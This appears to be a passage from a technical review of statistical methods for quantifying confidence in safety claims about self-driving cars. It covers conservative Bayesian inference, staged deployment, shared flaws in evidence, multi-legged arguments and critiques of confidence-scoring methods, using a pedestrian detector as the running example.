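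Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. They justify a *φ* of 0.9 by noting that dangerous scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer. This comparison supports the direction of the change, but not the specific value of 0.9. They also assume 80% confidence that the car meets a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 scenarios in each season. In their calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

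Even this may be too favourable. After 1,000 clean scenarios in winter and 200 in summer, they report a confidence of about 90% that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. That figure should be the lowest that any permitted prior gives, but the following prior satisfies all the stated beliefs and gives 85%:

| Winter | Summer | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Just meets the goal | Just meets the goal | 70% |
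| Just breaks the bound | Just breaks the bound | 10% |
| Never fails | Just breaks the bound | 10% |
| Always fails | Just meets the goal | 10% |

The 200 summer scenarios alone would give 83%, so the winter record adds about two percentage points. A single success in winter rules out the odd possibility in the last row. This lowers confidence in the summer claim from 80% to 78%, because that row counted in the claim's favour. The 2022 paper on unconditional improvement describes the same initial dip. An assessor could avoid the dip by stating a further belief that would be easy to defend, for example that the car doesn't fail in every winter scenario.

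### Extrapolating from a falling trend

Developers who release a new version every month may never have a long record for any one version, but they may have a clear trend, such as a steady fall in disengagements per mile. Software reliability growth models describe how failures become rarer as developers find and remove faults. An analyst fits several models to the history, compares each one's earlier forecasts with what happened next, and uses the errors to correct later forecasts, a step called recalibration. Zhao and colleagues made their 2019 forecasts of Waymo's disengagements this way. A company could use such a forecast to decide how many safety drivers to hire.

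A safety claim concerns the version that is about to go on the road, and a trend across earlier versions is weak evidence about that version. Suppose four successive versions of the detector miss 16, 8, 4 and 2 people per 10,000 encounters. A growth model might predict 1 for the fifth. If the latest retraining has gone wrong and the true figure is 20, the forecast stays at 1 until misses appear, the first after 500 encounters on average. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* makes the general objection that a falling average doesn't imply that every update is an improvement.

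The same study allows the forecast to be used more modestly, to help set the prior confidence for a conservative calculation. The analyst would first have to remove harmless takeovers from the history and add dangerous situations that nobody noticed. The model's predictions at 99% confidence would also have to be right about 99% of the time, and researchers have rarely checked growth models at such high confidence levels.

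### Staged deployment

Developers can also show only that the next stage of operation will probably pass without an accident, rather than that the failure rate is low enough for the whole life of a fleet. They can then use that stage as evidence for a larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how fast the exposure may grow.

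In the simplest version, the assessor has some prior confidence that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. After a period without accidents, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on the probability that a further period will also be accident-free. This bound depends only on the prior confidence and the length of the further period relative to the past one. With 92% prior confidence, the assessor can be 95% sure that a further period five times as long as the past one will be accident-free. Bishop and colleagues call the end of that further period the confidence horizon.

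The horizon is an amount of driving, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. In one example, five vehicles run for 24 months, and these 120 vehicle-months support 600 more. The same five vehicles would take ten years to drive those 600. If the factory adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to about 10 months in calendar time. Adding three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months. In both cases it then lengthens again as the larger fleet accumulates accident-free driving.

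Bishop and colleagues consider the method well suited to vehicles with simple tasks in closed environments, such as factories and mines, where a simple safety monitor might have no dangerous faults. For cars on public roads, they offer an approximation for the first months of testing. Their assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 1 in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident in each stage. Accident-free driving then supports three times as much further driving. One test car in the first month supports three in the second, and the developers can run nine in the third. Those 13 vehicle-months support another 39, or just over four months with nine cars. The 90% applies to each stage separately, and the risk of an accident over all the stages can approach 20%, the assessor's initial doubt about the accident rate.

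This approximation would soon stop holding for the pedestrian detector. If the assessor believes only that the detector probably misses at most 1 person in 10,000, it may miss people at exactly that rate, which would give it a 5% chance of missing someone within about 510 encounters. The 95% horizon for misses therefore can't exceed 510 or so encounters, however many clean ones came before. The horizon for harm is longer because the driver usually brakes. If drivers overlook 1 in 20 of the people the detector misses, both fail together in 1 encounter in 200,000, and the limit rises to about 10,000 encounters. To extend the horizon further, the developers need evidence for a stricter goal, or a claim that allows for a small number of failures.

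In the simplest version of the method, a single accident removes all confidence in the car's safety. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe car should have no accidents, but not for a large fleet, where some accidents are inevitable. The calculation also assumes that neither the vehicles nor their use changes between stages, but developers of self-driving cars often upgrade their software. If developers could show that no upgrade makes the car less safe, they could keep counting the earlier driving. Bishop and colleagues leave combining staged deployment with an uncertain *φ* to future work. Until someone works that out, a developer who retrains the detector between stages has to freeze the model for each stage or restart the count after each change.

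## Evidence that shares a flaw, and the dispute over a single number

Suppose the labelling guide for the pedestrian detector tells annotators to mark people who are standing or walking and doesn't mention wheelchair users. The detector learns from those labels to ignore wheelchair users. The developers test it on images labelled with the same guide, so they never count the misses. If the reviewers of the road trial also follow the guide, they won't record an encounter when the detector overlooks someone in a wheelchair. The benchmark score, the development record and the trial results then all suggest that the detector works, but together they provide no evidence about how well it detects wheelchair users.

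A shared data source can have the same effect, for instance if the training images, test images and trial all come from city centres. A wrong requirement can too. If the car needs 70 metres to stop on a wet road but the requirement asks for detection only within 50 metres, a detector can pass every test against the requirement and still detect people too late.

### How much a shared flaw costs

Suppose two lines of evidence support the claimed bound, and each has a 10% chance of being unsound. The assessor accepts the bound if at least one line is sound, so the remaining doubt is the chance that both are unsound. If the lines are independent, that chance is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If a single flaw accounts for all the doubt about both lines, the chance is still 10%, so the second line does not reduce the doubt.

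For cases between fully independent and fully shared flaws, let *s* be the chance of a flaw that ruins both lines of evidence, with any other flaws independent. If the doubt about each line is 0.1, the joint doubt is s + (0.1 − s)²/(1 − s).

| Chance of a shared flaw | Joint doubt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw nearly doubles the joint doubt. In principle, the joint doubt could also be below 1% if the two lines of evidence have such different weaknesses that they are rarely both unsound.

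### Counting one result twice

The prior confidence *θ* and the trial data are completely dependent when an assessor bases both on the same test result. Suppose the development record justifies a *θ* of 0.5, and the detector then handles 1,000 encounters without a miss. Conservative Bayesian inference raises the assessor's confidence in the bound of 1 in 1,000 to 71%. But if experts had already used those encounters to raise *θ* to 0.71, counting them again would give 86%. An assessor who counted every encounter twice would report 95% confidence after about 1,635 encounters, half the number needed to justify it, when the justified figure is 81%.

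Double counting is often less obvious. Experts may have heard how the trial is going before they state *θ*. Or the track record of comparable detectors may include an early version of this one, and the assessor may count that version's encounters again in the trial. To avoid this, the assessor can write down *θ* and the results behind it before anyone opens the trial data, then leave those results out of the trial.

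### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers call an argument with two separate lines of support "two-legged". *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) treats each leg as evidence that supports a claim only if certain assumptions are true. In its example, a program passes 4,603 tests without a failure. This gives 99% confidence that it fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, provided the tests represent actual use and are independent. A 1% doubt about those assumptions raises the total doubt from 1% to about 2%.

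More testing can't remove doubt about the assumptions. For the pedestrian detector with a *θ* of 0.9, 830 clean encounters give 95% confidence if the assumptions are certain. If the assessor has a 2% doubt about them, reaching 95% overall takes about 1,400 clean encounters, and if the doubt is 5% or more, no number of encounters is enough to reach 95%.

A second leg can help if its assumptions are different. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider two statistical legs, each giving 90% confidence if its assumptions were certain. A 10% doubt about those assumptions reduces the confidence from one leg alone to 81%. The table shows the confidence from both legs together.

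| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 81% |

These figures can't exceed 90%, because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two sound legs give no more confidence in the claim than one. If two sound legs made the claim certain, and the assumptions were independent, the confidence would be 97.2%, but they think that may be unrealistically optimistic.

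They also doubt that assumptions are ever fully independent. If developers discover that their tests didn't represent actual use, they have reason to suspect that they misunderstood the application in other ways, including when they wrote the requirements. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research that found even physicists, whose independent laboratories checked one another's work, were overconfident about the accuracy of physical constants for more than a century.

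### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a case with one leg based on testing and one on formal verification, a proof that the program meets its specification. The testing leg relies on an oracle, which is whatever decides whether each test answer was right. For the pedestrian detector, the oracle would be the reviewers using their labelling guide. Since people usually derive the oracle from the specification, an error in the specification makes an error in the oracle more likely.

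With one set of beliefs, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt that the program meets a bound of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, and the two together leave a 4.5% doubt. The second leg is clearly worthwhile, but the remaining doubt is about three times the 1.4% an assessor would get by multiplying the two doubts.

With other beliefs, adding a second successful leg lowers confidence:

| Evidence | Confidence in the bound |
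|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

In this example, a program written to a correct specification has about a 1% chance of being perfect, and the verification almost never passes an imperfect one. Littlewood and Wright also assume that any program passes verification against a wrong specification. A pass is therefore more than 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong, and it raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too, so the clean test record becomes less convincing.

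Testing alone can also lower confidence. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce it from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the chance that the oracle is missing failures rises from 0.6% to 47%.

The same thing could happen with the pedestrian detector. Suppose an assessor considers these possibilities:

| Possibility | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| The detector misses 1 person in 10,000, and the reviewers recognise misses | 90% |
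| The detector misses 1 in 100, and the reviewers recognise misses | 8% |
| The labelling guide is wrong, so the detector breaks its bound and the reviewers record no misses | 2% |

After 1,000 encounters without a recorded miss, confidence in the detector rises from 90% to 97.6%, because the second possibility is practically ruled out. After 30,000, it falls to 69%, because a good detector would probably have missed someone by then, whereas reviewers with the wrong guide would still have recorded no misses. The calculation resembles the one for endless clusters of misses, but a different kind of evidence can settle whether the guide is wrong. A second team could write its own guide and review a sample of the recordings, including stretches where the first team saw no pedestrian.

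Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs in their examples look unrealistic, and they don't say whether real experts would hold them. Their cautious assumptions about wrong specifications and oracles also strengthen the effect. The examples show that the effect can occur, but they don't establish how often it does.

### Defeaters that affect several branches

In an assurance case, assessors record such possibilities as defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a report that the detector misses wheelchair users. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as a suspicion that the reviewers wouldn't have noticed those misses. In the second case, the detector may still find every wheelchair user, but the trial doesn't show that it does.

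The table applies five defeaters from the Adelard sensor template to the pedestrian detector. The mitigations also come from the template, but the examples and the affected evidence are specific to the detector.

| Defeater | Example | Evidence affected | Suggested mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has validated the data | The labelling guide omits wheelchair users | Benchmark, development, and the trial if reviewers use the same guide | More checks, diverse data, guidance for labelling |
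| The data don't represent the real world | All images come from city centres | Benchmark, development, and the trial if it uses the same streets | Add data, compare the features of the data sets |
| The trials omit critical situations | No child runs out between parked cars | Trial | Inject faults based on past incidents |
| The test process is flawed | Reviewers watch only the moments when the detector reported someone | Trial | Audit the tests |
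| The metrics don't measure safety | Developers count frames instead of encounters | Benchmark and development | Link the metrics to the hazard analysis |

The problems in the first two rows are the most serious because they can affect every line of evidence. The template assigns most of its defeaters to a single branch, so an assessor who works through the branches separately could record the same flaw several times without noticing. A mitigation can also make the problem worse. For example, shared labelling guidance makes annotators more consistent, but any mistake in it affects all the data.

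Bloomfield and colleagues suggest starting with a confidence in a claim, estimating the additional doubt from the defeaters, and calculating a new confidence. A side claim has to justify the calculation. They describe the "calculus of confidence" as very much a research topic. They expect that in many cases assessors will reduce each defeater until they judge it insignificant, and then leave the original confidence unchanged. But if ten defeaters each leave a doubt of 1%, the total doubt could be as high as 10%.

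### Confidence in each item of evidence

Burton and colleagues identify six "assurance claim points" in the case for a learned pedestrian detector. At each one, the developers have to add an argument for relying on that part of the case. Two points concern the whole car: whether the assumptions about its surroundings are valid, and whether the detector's performance targets are strict enough. The other four concern the training process, the training data, the test data and the test results.

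Using a test result as evidence means justifying the step from "the score on this sample reached its target" to "the detector is reliable enough on all the inputs it will meet". This step requires the four conditions that Burton and colleagues set for a performance test, which include a test set that is representative and able to expose faults. They also use the conditions to judge methods of testing. They think a test set reveals weaknesses on realistic images but is likely to have biases similar to those of the training data. It is also poorly suited to finding sensitivity to small changes in an image, which a robustness analysis is designed to find.

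They conclude that developers need a combination of methods with different limitations. Their formula for combining evidence requires every measurement to reach its own target. It doesn't account for a single flaw that makes all the measurements reach their targets when they shouldn't, so developers have to look for such flaws when they argue for each item of evidence.

### Calculating confidence for a whole argument

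Some researchers calculate a single confidence for the top claim from the confidence in each part of the argument. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) notes that these methods are themselves subject to uncertainty and subjective judgement, because they need reliable confidence values for the parts. The methods also differ in how they treat dependence.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain factors, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each factor. An assessor can include a shared flaw, for example by drawing arrows from "labelling guide is correct" to both the test result and the trial result. The tables are difficult to fill in. Littlewood and Wright kept their network simple enough to solve with algebra, and were surprised by how complicated it still was. They warn that people who only run numbers through a software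 tool might not notice strange results, or might trust them.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted instead of dividing it all between "true" and "false". Suppose the development record and the trial each justify a belief of 0.9 that the claim is true and leave 0.1 uncommitted. Dempster's rule, the standard way of combining them, gives a belief of 0.99, the same as for independent doubts, because the rule assumes independent sources.

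Dempster's rule can hide conflict between sources. If the trial instead justified a belief of 0.9 that the claim is false, 81% of the combined belief would be contradictory. The rule discards this 81% and rescales the rest, which leaves 0.47 for "true", 0.47 for "false" and 0.05 uncommitted. An assessor who looked only at these numbers would see an even balance with little uncertainty, even though one of the two sources must be badly wrong.

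Belief-based scores include subjective logic, the calculus used in CUBICS. Simpler versions rate each claim, for example from −2 for "strongly unsatisfied" to 2 for "strongly satisfied", and take a weighted average. This is easy to calculate, but it does not account for a flaw shared by several claims, and strong evidence for one claim can offset a lack of evidence for another.

### What Graydon and Holloway found

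Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 such methods and published their results in a journal in 2017. The fuller account is Graydon and Holloway (2016), *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, and one used weighted averages. Where possible, Graydon and Holloway reproduced an example from the original paper and then changed it to see whether the result remained plausible. They found implausible results for nine of the methods. Two of the others had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the example for the third wasn't suitable for this kind of test.

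One Dempster–Shafer method scored how well the evidence supported the claim that developers had dealt with every hazard. The table shows what happened to this score when Graydon and Holloway changed the argument.

| Argument | Score for the top claim |
|---|---|
| 21 hazards, all with favourable evidence | 0.801 |
| The same, but with very unfavourable evidence for one hazard | 0.765 |
| The same evidence, with 19 of the well-supported hazards described as one | 0.079 |

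In the second row, good evidence about 20 hazards hides bad evidence about the remaining one, and the method still rates the argument acceptable. The third row describes the same system and evidence, but merging the hazards changes the rating.

In a method based on Bayesian networks, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that its list of hazards was complete. When confidence in the list was 85%, confidence in safety was 89.5%. Reducing confidence in the list to 0.1%, which means the developers had almost certainly missed a hazard, lowered confidence in safety only to 86.4%.

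The methods also had little evidence in their favour. Only two of the 12 came with an empirical assessment. In one, 31 master's students judged steps in an argument, and their judgements differed from the method's results about as much as they differed from their own earlier judgements. But the researchers had used the students' answers to calibrate the method, and didn't say whether they had tested it on separate data. In the other, 13 of 21 surveyed safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, but the survey didn't test whether it did.

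Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to approve a critical system without strong evidence that the results are trustworthy. Because a counterexample shows that a method can fail but not how often, they also propose testing whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different sound arguments about the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

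Their criticism applies if an assessor uses one of these methods to turn the development record into *θ*. It doesn't apply directly to conservative Bayesian inference on trial data, which uses a statistical model of the trials instead of scoring a whole argument.

### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building assurance cases, and the Adelard templates draw on it. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) leave probabilities until last. Assessors must first establish that the argument is logically sound, so that the top claim follows if every supporting claim is true. They must also search for defeaters and resolve each one or accept it as a residual doubt. The aim is an argument that no credible new information would overturn. Assessors then calculate confidence to find weak parts of the argument or to compare the cost of more evidence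 with its benefit.

Developers can accept a residual doubt only if its risk is small. A doubt that poses a significant risk by itself remains a defeater, which they have to remove or mitigate. Minor doubts are acceptable if there are few enough of them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be fine but 100 would not. They call a doubt negligible if even many similar ones together would pose little risk. For the pedestrian detector, a wrong labelling guide would be a significant doubt, while a few slightly misplaced boxes might be negligible.

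Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence in the top claim by multiplying the confidences in all the supporting claims or by adding up the doubts. Both calculations always gave a very low confidence, whatever the structure of the argument, and Bloomfield and Rushby no longer generally recommend them. In their new method, the formula depends on how the supporting claims work together. The table applies the main formulas to three supporting claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

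| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All must be true, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers an equal share of the possible problems | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Each addresses the same problems, complete overlap | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Each addresses the same problems, independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

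The same three confidences can therefore give a result anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the claims are related. Benchmark, development and trial evidence for one sensor would usually belong in the last two rows. If the assessor can't rule out shared flaws, the safe choice is the highest single confidence, 90%.

The treatment of side claims is harder to defend. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and code analysis gives 90%, so together they give 99.5% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply this by 90%, their confidence in the side claim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5%. But doubt about independence shouldn't reduce confidence below the 95% from testing alone. Even if the methods overlap completely, the assessor still has that 95%, so the overall figure should be at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about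 99%.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't apply to their method, because assessors would reject an argument with very weak evidence for one hazard before calculating anything. This answers the extreme cases well but is less convincing when a claim is only just acceptable, because an average can hide its weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the calculation would draw attention to a claim with lower confidence than the others, but the assessor would have to look at the separate figures, not only the total.

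They also dismiss the problem of regrouping hazards as contrived. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. Weighting each claim by its share of the risk solves this problem, though somebody then has to justify the weights. If the first claim covers half the risk, its ten parts together also cover half, and the average stays at 72.5%.

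### For and against a single number

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that a proper assessment of risk requires a number for the confidence in a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give examples of both words and numbers misleading people. During the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

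Bloomfield and Rushby report that Barrett and colleagues (2025) examined the claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. They estimated 48% confidence that the company would detect a new kind of cyberattack in time, 81% that it would then update its safety case in time, and 56% that it would then take the system offline in time. All three steps have to succeed, and each later estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the overall confidence is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%. The doubts about the three steps add up to more than 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. Both results show that the argument is too weak, but only the separate estimates show that detection is the weakest step.

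Bloomfield and Rushby cite a 2025 study by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, which found that practitioners who assess safety cases doubted that a nuanced judgement can be "reduced to a number" and that quantitative methods give trustworthy results. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that using numbers only as a supplement will reduce these concerns, but they don't test this.

Even a justified confidence isn't enough to calculate the risk. The assessor also has to estimate how bad the sensor would be if the argument were wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

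R = P · R₁ + (1 − P) · R₂,

where P is the confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is right and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the pedestrian detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000. If it would miss 1 in 500 when the argument is wrong, the expected miss rate is at most about 1 in 950. If it would miss 1 in 20, perhaps because a wrong labelling guide affected all the evidence, the expected rate could be as high as 1 in 290. Nearly three-quarters of those misses would come from the 5% of cases in which the argument is wrong.
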